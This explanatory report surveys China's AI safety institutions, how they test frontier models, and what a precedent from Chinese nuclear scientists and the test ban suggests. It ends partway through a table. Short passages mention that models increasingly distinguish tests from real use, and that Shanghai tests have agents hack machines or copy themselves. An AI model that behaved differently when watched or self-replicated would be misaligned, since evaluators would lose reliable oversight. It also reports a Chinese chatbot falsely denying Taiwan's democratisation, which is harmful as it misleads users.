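# China's AI safety institutions and their role in international engagement

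## What should a reader know first about AI safety and the Chinese state?

China has a small set of institutions that study severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. They include state-backed laboratories, a testing body under the industry ministry, centres at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and one private social enterprise, Concordia AI. Since February 2025, several of them have also dealt with foreigners under a joint name, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Their researchers test AI models, sign statements with Western scientists and advise officials. The internet regulator, not these institutions, has the power to keep a model off the Chinese market.

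A foreign government or laboratory that wants to discuss these risks with China therefore has to work out whom to talk to and whether that person has influence at home. Sheehan observes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the Chinese bureaucracy written after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, that the people best placed to engage with Americans often hold no real power, while the powerful often have little experience of foreigners or little wish to meet them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in Washington too. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). By mid-November, public statements had still not made clear who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China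 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### The risks and the tests

General-purpose AI means models that can do many kinds of task, such as writing prose, producing software or answering chemistry questions. Frontier AI means the most capable of these models at a given time. Frontier risk is the risk of severe harm from frontier AI, and most discussion of it concerns misuse and loss of control. Misuse includes using a model to help carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

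This vocabulary is not purely Western. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is the closest thing to a shared scientific reference on the subject. China was among the countries that nominated members of its advisory panel, two Tsinghua professors (Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang) served as senior advisers, and a Concordia AI staff member was in the writing group.

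An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might check whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, or whether it can find and exploit security flaws in software. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to build biological weapons. They also report that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a test that finds no problems is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

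An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body whose job is to study or test advanced AI for risk. Britain and the United States created the first ones as new government organisations. Both institutes test companies' models for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, and the American one is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Canada, France and India formed theirs by joining existing institutions, and China followed that pattern with CnAISDA. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and does no testing of its own, although several of its members do.

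### What a Chinese "safety" test measures

Chinese has a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". English speakers tend to use "safety" for general harms, such as those from a faulty aircraft, and "security" where there is an adversary. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* notes that Chinese discussions of AI lack this distinction. The Party uses the word even more broadly. "Comprehensive national security" covers politics, the economy and culture, and its primary goal is to protect the Party's hold on power, according to Decoding China's glossary entry *Security*. So a Chinese document on AI *anquan* may concern a bioweapon, a data leak, criticism of one-party rule, or all three. Some translators write "safety/security", as in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

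The standard that chatbot developers must meet is at the political end of this range. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), it lists 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" first. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every language their service supports, and update it at least monthly. In a set of sample questions, partly written by a body central to drafting the standard, Taiwan's democratisation comes under "undermining national unity". When the project's researchers asked a model from the Chinese company Zhipu about this subject, it replied that Taiwan had no such process, which is a safe answer under the sample questions.

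The same regime also covers harms that Western regulators would recognise. *Translation Snapshot* (2025), from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, lists algorithmic bias, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement among the risks in the 2024 technical document on which the standard builds. An early draft of that document also mentioned AI deception and the production of biological weapons as long-term risks, but the first draft of the national standard did not.

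Frontier risks appear in a separate text, the AI Safety Governance Framework. Two bodies under the internet regulator publish it: TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, and CNCERT, the cybersecurity emergency response team. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, covers nuclear, biological and chemical misuse as well as loss of control. The framework is not binding, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysts stressed, but they thought it might preview future standards and perhaps regulations. Sheehan later wrote that TC260 has been using the list of risks as a roadmap for new technical standards, which partly supports their view. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. That month, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that the regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks.

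Observers disagree about how much weight to give all this. Analysts at Carnegie see Chinese thinking on catastrophic risk moving closer to international thinking. China Media Project warns against that reading and points out that 10 of the 17 companies behind a much-praised safety pledge of December 2024 had also contributed to the standard with the political test questions. Both observations are accurate, but the documents are not equally binding. A company must satisfy the regulator on political content before it can legally launch a model, whereas version 2.0 of the Framework did not require anyone to test for loss of control. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted loss of control as a real risk but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

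Singer and colleagues found that Chinese testing bodies evaluate models for problems ranging from outputs that might harm the country's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, and that the quality of the work is sometimes hard to judge from outside. A foreign visitor who hears that a model has passed its *anquan* evaluation learns little without seeing the test questions.

### Who controls what

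The Chinese Communist Party and the government form two hierarchies, and the Party's is the stronger. The Party directs state bodies through reporting lines and through Party committees inside them. Xi Jinping and the Politburo Standing Committee are at the top. Below them, Party commissions set direction on subjects that cut across ministries, such as cyberspace, science and foreign affairs. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the large development plans, including the 2025 "AI+" initiative to spread AI through the economy. Bodies one level below the State Council issue almost all the rules on AI.

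The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the most important body for mandatory testing. It wrote the binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and it runs the system under which developers register and test models before launch. It is also the office of a Party commission on cyberspace chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, which gives it close access to the top leadership. China Media Project places the CAC directly under the Party's Propaganda Department, but Sheehan and the Asia Society both place it under the cyberspace commission. Its link to the Propaganda Department is through its head, Zhuang Rongwen, who is also a deputy head of that department. The drawback for foreign governments is that the CAC focuses on domestic matters, and Sheehan is not aware of it having much experience with technical talks with foreign officials.

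The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is China's economic planning agency. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently asked it to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. Nobody announced this role, and outsiders can't tell how well it works, but the NDRC has been the second signatory on key regulations since mid-2023. It also leads the AI+ plan and has a lot of influence over computing infrastructure. Sheehan considers it the best counterpart for a broad conversation about AI policy.

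The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial uses of AI and co-signs the rules of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Bodies under MIIT, above all the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), do much of the technical work behind those rules. The Ministry of Science and Technology once led on AI. It carried out the 2017 national plan, and may also have written it, and it sent a vice-minister to the first AI Safety Summit in Britain in 2023. Since a reorganisation that year, it has concentrated on research strategy and funding and on advising the leadership about where science is heading, and it now has little direct part in regulation.

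Foreigners are most likely to meet the Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA), which speaks for China on global AI governance. Its Department of Arms Control coordinates AI within the ministry. According to the Asia Society, the MFA lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the agencies that manage AI at home. The police, the intelligence service and the military also have a stake, particularly in cyber risks, but seldom join talks with foreigners.

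No single Chinese body both specialises in evaluating frontier AI risk and has the authority to act on its findings. China's delegations to AI talks reflect this split. When China and the United States held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, the foreign ministry led a Chinese team drawn from six bodies. The talks resumed in September 2026 under the trade negotiations, the commerce ministry announced (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), although trade officials have had little to do with AI policy beyond export controls.

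Diplomats call such official talks between governments Track 1. Track 2 talks are unofficial ones between experts or former officials, who can speak more freely but cannot commit anybody. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Yao and Zhang signed statements on "red lines" for AI alongside Western scientists, are Track 2.

### The institutions

Four kinds of organisation take part in these exchanges, and foreigners easily mistake one for another. A ministry can issue rules. A state-funded public institution, such as CAICT, does research and testing, often for a ministry, but cannot regulate in its own name. A university centre belongs to its university but can still influence policy, because Chinese leaders often draw policy ideas from academics and some professors advise them directly. A private non-profit or social enterprise is outside the state hierarchy but still operates under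 Chinese law and needs officials' tolerance.

Most of the expertise on frontier risk sits outside the ministries, in eight bodies.

| Body | Founded | Sponsor | Main work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2020 | Government-backed | AI research; frontier risk framework and evaluations |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | 2018 | Government-backed | AI research; safety evaluations |
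| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | 2025 | Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to the Asia Society | Safety and governance research |
| CAICT | 1957, as a telecommunications institute | MIIT | Testing, standards, policy research |
| Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua | 2020 | Tsinghua University | Policy advice, notably to the MFA |
| Center for International Security and Strategy, Tsinghua | 2018 | Tsinghua University | Security research, including US–China relations |
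| Concordia AI | 2020 | None in the state; a social enterprise | Risk monitoring, reporting, Track 2 contacts |
| CnAISDA | 2025 | Network of existing bodies; reportedly under the NDRC | Representing China abroad; advising government |

### Influence and independence

Sheehan expects that, for now, the most important steps on AI safety will be those each country takes at home, and that international agreements will be secondary. If that is right, a Chinese expert's signature on a joint statement matters less than that expert's ability to change policy in Beijing.

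Influence here means evidence that experts' advice changed a decision, a text or a budget. Access means only that officials listen. Xue Lan of Tsinghua has about as much access as an academic can get. He is the founding dean of the Institute for AI International Governance, which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs relies on heavily. He also chairs a national expert committee on AI governance and advises the State Council. He may well have changed a rule or a negotiating position, but these appointments alone are not evidence that he did.

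Timing is also a poor guide to influence. In May 2026 Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's security centre, called for China and the United States to set up communication mechanisms for AI incidents, one of several expert proposals collected in Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). Four months later the two governments agreed to set up such mechanisms. Her advice may have helped, but eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reported that economic officials from both countries had been discussing such a channel in the days before the summit, and the idea is obvious to anyone who knows the history of nuclear hotlines.

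An expert's seat on a body where officials draft the text would be better evidence of influence. TC260's new working group on AI safety leads many of the standards that follow from the Framework, and Sheehan thinks it will likely become central to how the Chinese state deals with frontier risk. Even if an expert sat on it, someone would have to compare drafts to find out what that expert changed. The wider academic debate probably matters less. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, much of it has had limited effect on policymaking.

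Independence, as distinct from influence, is the freedom to choose one's own questions, publish unwelcome findings and disagree with the state or a funder. An institute within a ministry's system may be able to shape a standard but not criticise it, while officials may never read an outside group's criticism. An organisation's formal status is only a first indication of its independence. Better evidence would be that it published a finding a Chinese developer or ministry had reason to dislike and was still working on the same question a year later.

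## How did China's nuclear scientists come to influence arms control policy?

People who hope that China's AI institutions will help bring about an international agreement can point to the country's nuclear weapons scientists as a precedent. In the 1980s and 1990s, a small group of them took up arms control, got to know their American counterparts and supplied experts to the negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In 1996 China signed the treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, including the tests these scientists had used to develop new warheads.

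China's nuclear scientists had become what some call a technical cadre, a lasting group of specialists whom a state relies on to analyse, negotiate and carry out agreements on a technology. The scientists mostly did not talk their government into restraint. Diplomats made the case for signing, while the weapons laboratories asked for more tests. The scientists seem to have affected when China signed more than whether it did.

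### How the expertise grew

China joined the Conference on Disarmament in 1980. Governments negotiate arms control treaties at this Geneva forum. China's representatives there came mainly from the foreign ministry's department for international organisations, according to *The Impact of Government Restructuring on Chinese Nuclear Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (Hsu 1999). Hsu was an analyst at Sandia, one of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, and worked on the laboratories' exchanges with China.

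A few years later, the American plan for a missile shield, known as the Strategic Defense Initiative, prompted Chinese research on arms control. Chinese leaders feared that a shield would weaken the deterrent value of their small arsenal, and that an arms race would pull China away from economic development. They needed a position on arms control, so several organisations began to study the subject.

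China's experts on nuclear weapons worked in the weapons programme. The China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), based mainly in Mianyang, Sichuan, designs the country's warheads. Its Beijing institute, the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics (IAPCM), does the theory and computer simulation. Both came under COSTIND, a defence science commission that China created in 1982 by merging three quarrelling military bodies. General Qian Shaojun, a former commander of the Lop Nur test site, ran COSTIND's arms control office and coordinated the laboratories' research.

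IAPCM was the first to take up arms control. In 1988 Hu Side, who later headed CAEP, founded a regular arms control seminar in Beijing with help from an Italian school on disarmament. A year later the institute started a research programme on science and national security. When IAPCM opened an arms control physics division in January 1997, the division had only eight research staff. Hsu nevertheless considered the nuclear specialists the only people in China with a solid grasp of both the strategy and the technology, and thought this gave them influence.

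The weapons laboratories also had unusual standing, in that they could choose which body they reported to, as few Chinese institutes could. When a new civilian ministry took over the nuclear industry in the 1980s, the laboratories suspected it of diverting their budget and chose to move under COSTIND instead.

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 1980 | China joins the Conference on Disarmament |
| 1982 | China creates COSTIND |
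| 1984 | China joins the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| 1988–89 | IAPCM starts its seminar and its research programme |
| March 1992 | China joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| January 1994 | Test ban negotiations open in Geneva |
| 1995 | CAEP starts a programme on verification technology |
| July 1996 | China carries out its last announced test |
| September 1996 | China signs the test ban |
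| January 1997 | IAPCM opens its arms control physics division |
| Autumn 1997 | The foreign ministry creates an arms control department |
| April 1998 | The army's new armaments department starts absorbing COSTIND's arms control staff |

Some of the institutions that seem to have led China to sign the test ban treaty were created after it signed. Sha Zukang, who had been China's chief test ban negotiator, became the first head of the foreign ministry's arms control department a year after the signing. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, which brings together experts and receives foreign visitors, was founded in 2001. According to the test ban treaty organisation (CTBTO), its head discussed the treaty with specialists at the association on his first visit to China.

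### Contact with foreign scientists

The link between the American and Chinese weapons laboratories began with a friendship between Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, and Ray Nix. They were postdoctoral fellows together in Copenhagen in the 1960s, before Nix joined the Los Alamos laboratory. Yang visited Los Alamos with a Chinese delegation in 1978 and spent the next 16 years arranging visits in both directions. Hecker (2026), who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, tells this history from the American side in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*.

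Scientists sometimes gained surprising access to the other country's nuclear sites. In 1982 Yang arranged for Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director, to visit Lop Nur, where Agnew walked through the tunnels and took rock samples home. His hosts asked for help with the electronic locks that prevent an unauthorised detonation, but the US Department of Energy refused, citing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1988 Yang brought five weapons scientists to Los Alamos, including Yu Min, the father of the Chinese hydrogen bomb.

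Yang also told Hecker that he could deal directly with CAEP if he came to China as a scientist but had to go through COSTIND if he came as an official, with "no mixing" of the two. In 1994, Hecker found that CAEP's director could approve foreign visits and collaborations on his own signature if no foreign officials took part.

Other contacts were limited to discussion and did not require anyone to open a laboratory. Pugwash, an international network of scientists who work to reduce the risk of war, held arms control seminars in Beijing at which CAEP's Du Xiangwan represented China. Du knew several leading American arms control physicists. Through the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control, people from the weapons programme could meet the US National Academy of Sciences' Committee on International Security and Arms Control.

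The official laboratory exchange was more ambitious. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle 1998) dates it from a State Department request in July 1994. Hecker, who had lobbied for it, replies that the request grew out of more than a decade of contacts. The three American weapons laboratories worked with CAEP and later with a civilian institute, the China Institute of Atomic Energy. Each side covered its own costs. Six American agencies supervised the work, while CAEP needed COSTIND's approval.

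Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. The largest project was a week-long demonstration near Beijing in June 1998 of equipment for guarding and counting nuclear material. Other proposals failed, including an American one to jointly analyse the seismic signals of mining blasts, which would have helped both countries tell a blast from a nuclear test. CAEP said this was outside its scope, and the institute that ran China's tests declined because it feared revealing the yields of past explosions.

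Washington limited the programme to non-proliferation and the control of nuclear material, while CAEP mostly wanted joint work in basic science. Hu Side told Hecker in 2004 that only about 100 of CAEP's 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related tasks. Hecker believed that Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with China's weapons designers because of the narrow American agenda.

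The exchange ended in 1999 because of an espionage scandal. A House committee under Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. Press reports that March pointed to Los Alamos. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secret information by spying, but thought China had more likely used it to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also saw possible value in scientific contacts and called for a separate assessment of them. The American laboratories replied in *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* that elaborate controls had covered the exchanges from the beginning. Their reply did not save the exchange, and China in turn cut off contact with the laboratories.

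Attempts to restart the exchange failed over a letter in which General Qian wanted the Americans to state that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Bush administration officials could agree to "legal" but not "beneficial", and the Obama administration did not sign such a letter either. Meanwhile, CAEP's people kept meeting the National Academy's committee through the Scientists Group.

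The best evidence that this contact changed anything concerns nuclear safeguards, the accounting that shows nobody has diverted material to weapons. By July 1994, five Chinese specialists had completed long stays at American laboratories, and Hecker credits them with laying the foundation of China's safeguards system. They first applied their training at the country's two nuclear power plants. The case for an effect on the test ban is weaker, because the joint projects started after China had signed it. Any influence must have come through the earlier visits and seminars.

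### The test ban

On 5 October 1993, before the talks opened, China promised to work for a treaty "no later than 1996" (Zou 1998, *China and the CTBT Negotiations*). Gill and Medeiros (2000), in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, infer that the leadership had agreed to a treaty in principle by then, perhaps on the understanding that some testing could continue. The terms and timing were still open to dispute.

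The army, the defence industry and above all the weapons laboratories were on one side. They argued that China was "not technically ready" for a test ban, though they did not oppose one in principle. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests and China only about 40. The Americans were also spending heavily on ways to keep their weapons reliable without testing. Chinese scientists worried that if the United States built missile defences too, China might lose the ability to retaliate.

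Hecker heard this advice firsthand. In March 1994 Du Xiangwan told him that China would certainly sign, but only after a few more tests. That October, scientists at Mianyang said the remaining time was crucial and they needed the tests to make their weapons safer. While Hecker was in China, CAEP set off a device at Lop Nur without his knowledge.

The scientists had told their visitor that the tests were meant to make warheads safer, which was true, but not that the tests also served to develop a more advanced warhead. Hecker draws on a 2025 history of the Chinese programme by Hui Zhang, a researcher at Harvard. Zhang found that the October 1994 test demonstrated principles for the more advanced warhead, which later enabled China to build missiles carrying several warheads each. China did not claim success with explosives that resist accidental detonation until its last test, on 29 July 1996.

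The scientists got much of what they asked for. Gill and Medeiros count six tests between June 1994 and July 1996, about twice China's usual rate. Zhang argues that one of them, on 8 June 1996, was two simultaneous explosions, which would raise China's all-time total from 45 tests to 46.

The foreign ministry led the other side, arguing that China's image as a responsible great power was at stake and that a treaty would help create peaceful conditions for economic growth. It also expected the ban to strengthen non-proliferation and encourage the United States and Russia to disarm. Sha was especially active in making this case to the military leadership. But individuals did not always share their institution's position. Zou, a military officer at COSTIND, wrote in January 1994 that a test ban was inevitable. Wu Xueqian, a former foreign minister, said two years later that China would not sign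 unconditionally.

Both camps had people at the talks. Sha (2014) recalls in *US can untie the nuclear knot* that Jiang Zemin appointed him ambassador for disarmament in early 1995, which made him chief negotiator. Zou was a negotiator and technical expert who attended meetings on seismic and other kinds of verification, according to the biographical note in Zou (1999), *Chinese Perspectives on the South Asian Nuclear Tests*. Several IAPCM scientists gave the delegation technical support. The five nuclear powers also held weekly consultations alongside the main talks, so Chinese delegates regularly met counterparts from the other states whose programmes the treaty would constrain.

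China entered the negotiations with demands that the other countries disliked, including an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions. Canada's delegate told the Conference on Disarmament that the exemption had no support there. China also objected to the proposed verification and inspection procedures. Gill and Medeiros think it likely that these positions served the test programme, since an exemption would have allowed further explosions and the arguments used up time. The timing of China's concessions supports their view. In early June 1996 China announced that it would carry out one more test and then stop, and shortly afterwards it dropped its main objections.

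According to Zou, China held firm on two points late in the talks. It wanted to prevent abuse of on-site inspections and to require every state capable of testing to join before the treaty took legal effect. China won the second point. The final text requires 44 named states to ratify, including India, Pakistan and Israel, and that requirement has kept the treaty out of force ever since. The idea of allowing peaceful explosions also partly survived. According to *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, any member can ask a review conference, which may meet every ten years, to consider allowing them.

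By then China was isolated. The United States, Russia and Britain had stopped testing years earlier, and France finished its last series of tests in January 1996. Japan had frozen its grants to China over the tests. People in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan protested at Chinese embassies. Some analysts believed China called off a test in autumn 1995 to calm its neighbours.

The leadership sided with the foreign ministry and rejected the military's advice to continue testing. China signed the test ban treaty on 24 September 1996, the second country to do so, after the United States. According to Zou, China signed because it had long supported nuclear disarmament, needed a peaceful environment for economic development and already had an effective force for self-defence. She adds that China was not entirely satisfied with the text but considered it the best available.

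In November 1999, a month after the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), Sha said his government was urging China's legislature to quickly ratify the treaty, which China had already signed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia, China Continue to Support CTBT*. Fifteen years later China still had not ratified it, and Sha blamed American behaviour. He was sure China would ratify it if the United States did so first.

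### Why did China sign?

Scholars disagree about whether China had changed its beliefs about what makes it secure or had only found a new way to pursue the same aims. Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, called the first "learning" and the second "adaptation" in "Learning versus Adaptation" (1996). He leaned towards adaptation as the explanation for Chinese arms control policy up to that point. His article came out in January 1996, so it could not take account of the signature.

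His later book, *Social States* (2008), added that governments that take part in international institutions may come to care about their standing there. They then accept a policy's drawbacks to win approval or avoid disgrace, even if nobody has persuaded them that the policy is good for their security. Johnston called this social influence, as distinct from persuasion, and used the test ban as a leading example.

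Of these explanations, learning fits the treaty case worst. If the weapons scientists had come to believe that a test ban made China safer, they should have been asking for fewer tests. Hsu warned at the time that Chinese arms control experts were not necessarily advocates of arms control, and that the purpose of their research was to let China negotiate with its "eyes wide open". The scientists learned a great deal about how to verify a treaty, but that is different from changing their view of national security. Zou, who predicted a ban but did not necessarily want one, is a partial exception.

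Adaptation explains the timetable well. China promised a treaty by 1996, doubled its pace of testing, raised objections while it tested, and conceded once its test programme was nearly finished. Its weapons may also have been further along than Western analysts assumed. But the military still wanted to test in 1996. If its advice was sincere, signing meant a real sacrifice, and tactics alone do not explain why the leadership accepted it. China also stopped testing without waiting for the treaty to take legal effect, which weakens the argument that the sacrifice was small because China had insisted on a condition that made the treaty unlikely to take effect soon.

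The remaining explanations are standing and pressure. Gill and Medeiros give most weight to foreign pressure, which took effect through a debate between Chinese institutions. The material pressure was modest. Japan froze its grants and considered freezing its soft loans, which made up most of its official funding for China, but left the loans in place. It seems to have mattered more that China, after decades of calling for disarmament, would have been alone in opposing a treaty that most of the developing world wanted. This explanation is close to Johnston's account of social influence and differs mainly in emphasis. Johnston explains why a government might care about disapproval, while Gill and Medeiros show who in Beijing turned that concern into an argument for signing.

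A dispute in 1995 shows how concern for relations with friendly countries could shape China's arms control policy. Governments were deciding whether to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period. In the Wilson Center's *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (2016), Sha says that Beijing switched at the last minute to supporting only a 25-year extension, and that he persuaded it to return to supporting indefinite extension. He argued that China would be opposing many friendly developing countries that were already sponsoring indefinite extension, and that the sponsors had a majority anyway. He also gave a security reason, warning that a 25-year limit would tell other countries when they could start to build weapons.

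Sha is the only source for that story, in which he is the hero. In the same interview, he misremembers the years China joined both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the atomic energy agency. Gill and Medeiros's account of the internal debate on the test ban relies partly on interviews with unnamed people in Beijing, so it may exaggerate the foreign ministry's victory. The pattern of testing, which does not depend on anyone's memory, suggests a bargain in which the diplomats got the treaty and the scientists got time to prepare for it.

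### Five questions for any expert group

The nuclear case suggests what to ask about any group of experts whom outsiders hope will influence a state.

1. Who employs it? CAEP's scientists worked for the weapons programme. That gave their advice weight, and it also gave them a reason to want more tests.
2. What does it alone know? After a workshop on export controls in 1997, a CAEP representative told the Americans that "the government has to listen to us", because nobody else in China knew the critical technologies. That knowledge had limits. When a ban on producing bomb material came up, the military's experts complained that the civilian nuclear corporation controlled the data.
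3. To whom does it report? COSTIND answered to both the Central Military Commission and the State Council, which put the laboratories one step from the top. Prindle observed, however, that contact between scientists and decision-makers tended to be ad hoc and to depend on personal relationships, so an organisation chart gives only part of the answer.
4. Does it meet foreign peers regularly? One visit produces acquaintances. The Scientists Group kept up its meetings for years, including the years when the laboratories had no contact with each other.
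5. Does it join negotiations? Zou and the IAPCM scientists worked on the treaty while governments could still change the text. It is also worth asking who carries out the agreement afterwards. In China, responsibility for on-site inspections went to the institute that had run the tests, and CAEP had no major role.

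## What do the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing institutes study and test?

China's nuclear weapons scientists had influence partly because nobody else in the country understood the technology. No state institute is in that position with AI, because private companies build most of China's leading models. But an institute that tests those models well can know more than officials do about how dangerous they are.

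The Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) all do state-backed safety research. The Shanghai laboratory has the most developed tests, in which AI agents try to break into computers or copy themselves to other machines. Beijing-AISI covers a much wider range of risks. BAAI mainly develops models.

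### The three institutes

The Shanghai AI Laboratory opened in 2020 with the city government's backing. It assesses the risks of AI models and also develops its own, the open-weight Intern family, which anyone can download and run. Its director, Zhou Bowen, used to run AI research at the online retailer JD.com. In March 2026 Zhou also became chair of the new AI safety working group at the standards committee TC260, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. At the group's first meeting, he called on members to anticipate frontier risks and explore how countries could recognise each other's test results.

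The laboratory's earlier tests were mostly sets of questions. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) describes two. SALAD-Bench included more than 200 questions on subjects such as biological and chemical harm, malware and psychological manipulation. FLAMES tested for harmlessness in the usual sense and for Chinese values such as harmony.

BAAI began in 2018 with support from the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing city government. It became known abroad for WuDao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters that it announced in 2021. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led the project, also co-founded Zhipu, the company now called Z.AI. BAAI still releases models and runs FlagEval, a platform for comparing how well models perform.

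BAAI took up safety early. In 2019 it published the Beijing AI Principles, asking developers to control risks and plan for more advanced systems. More recently, Yang Yaodong of Peking University has led BAAI's work on the safety of large models. Concordia AI's 2024 survey lists work by Yang on "weak-to-strong correction", in which a weaker model learns to correct a stronger one. This could help if people ever have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The survey credits the work to Peking University, and BAAI's contribution is often hard to separate from that of the universities whose professors work with it. BAAI has been on the US export blacklist since 2025.

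Zeng Yi, who once headed BAAI's centre for AI ethics and safety, now leads Beijing-AISI. The institute is not known for building large models, and it is closely tied to Zeng's laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which works on brain-inspired AI. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which describes the institute's main set of tests, has 21 authors. Twenty list the institute as an affiliation, and 18 list Zeng's laboratory. Beijing-AISI therefore looks more like an existing research group with a new mandate than a separate workforce, although it may have staff who don't write papers.

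Beijing-AISI also published a practical tool in early 2026, when OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI agent operate a user's computer, was spreading quickly through China. The tool checks whether an OpenClaw installation is secure.

Zeng also co-led an international consensus document, the World Internet Conference's report, with a Cambridge researcher, and members of Beijing-AISI were in the writing group (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*). The report recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before release, set capability thresholds in advance and keep the ability to shut a system down. It ranks crime, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing current concerns. It calls for forward-looking study of catastrophic risks because nobody yet understands well what would trigger them. Dozens of companies, universities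 and official bodies contributed, so the ranking may not be Zeng's own.

### From a test result to a decision

In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary procedure for developers of general-purpose models. Following the usual stages of industrial risk management, a developer identifies the risks, sets thresholds, analyses the model, compares the results with the thresholds and reduces the risks that are too high. The framework also covers governance, such as who is responsible for each decision.

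To assess the risk of cyber attack, for example, the developer first describes how the harm could come about, using what the framework calls E-T-C analysis, which covers the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. In one scenario, the environment might be an agent with internet access, the threat source a criminal gang, and the capability the skill to find and exploit software flaws. The same skill would be less worrying in a model that only vetted security firms could use.

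The Shanghai AI Laboratory's cyber tests use Google's distinction between two main routes to harm. In "uplift", the model helps a human attacker who would otherwise lack the skill or time. In "autonomy", the model carries out the attack itself, from looking for a target to reaching the final objective.

The developer then needs two thresholds. A "yellow line" is an early warning, while a "red line" marks a level of risk that is intolerable. Together they divide models into three zones:

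| Zone | Where the model stands | What the developer should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Below the yellow line | Release it as usual and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | Between the lines | Strengthen safeguards and control deployment |
| Red | Past the red line | Suspend deployment, development or both |

The Shanghai team measures uplift with "capture the flag" challenges from CyBench, a public American benchmark. In each challenge, a model has to get into a server and find a hidden piece of text. The model works as an agent inside a sealed-off computer with standard hacking tools. To measure autonomy, the team uses its own PACEbench. Its scenarios range from a single vulnerable machine to several that the agent must attack in sequence, and some of the targets have active defences.

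The team then compares the results with the thresholds. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) reports the lab's first assessment, in which no model crossed the yellow line for cyber offence. Under the framework, a developer could release such a model normally and keep monitoring it. If the next version could break into one machine and use it to reach others without help, and this crossed the yellow line, the developer would have to add safeguards, perhaps by blocking attack requests or limiting access, and test again. A model past the red line should not be released at all.

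The Shanghai laboratory cannot impose any of this. Most of the models it assesses belong to other companies, which can ignore the result.

Open-weight models are a further problem, because a company can't control who uses a model once people have downloaded it, and users can strip out the safeguards. A developer therefore has to decide before release whether the model would still be acceptable without them, and "controlled deployment" is hardly an option afterwards. Concordia AI has since addressed open-weight models in a separate document, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), with contributors from Z.AI. The involvement of a leading developer makes it more likely that at least one company will use the framework.

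### The Shanghai assessments

The laboratory's first assessment covered seven risks. No model crossed a red line, but the results differed a lot by risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the laboratory's version 1.5 update, revised the tests for five of the seven risks.

| Risk | July 2025 result | February 2026 update |
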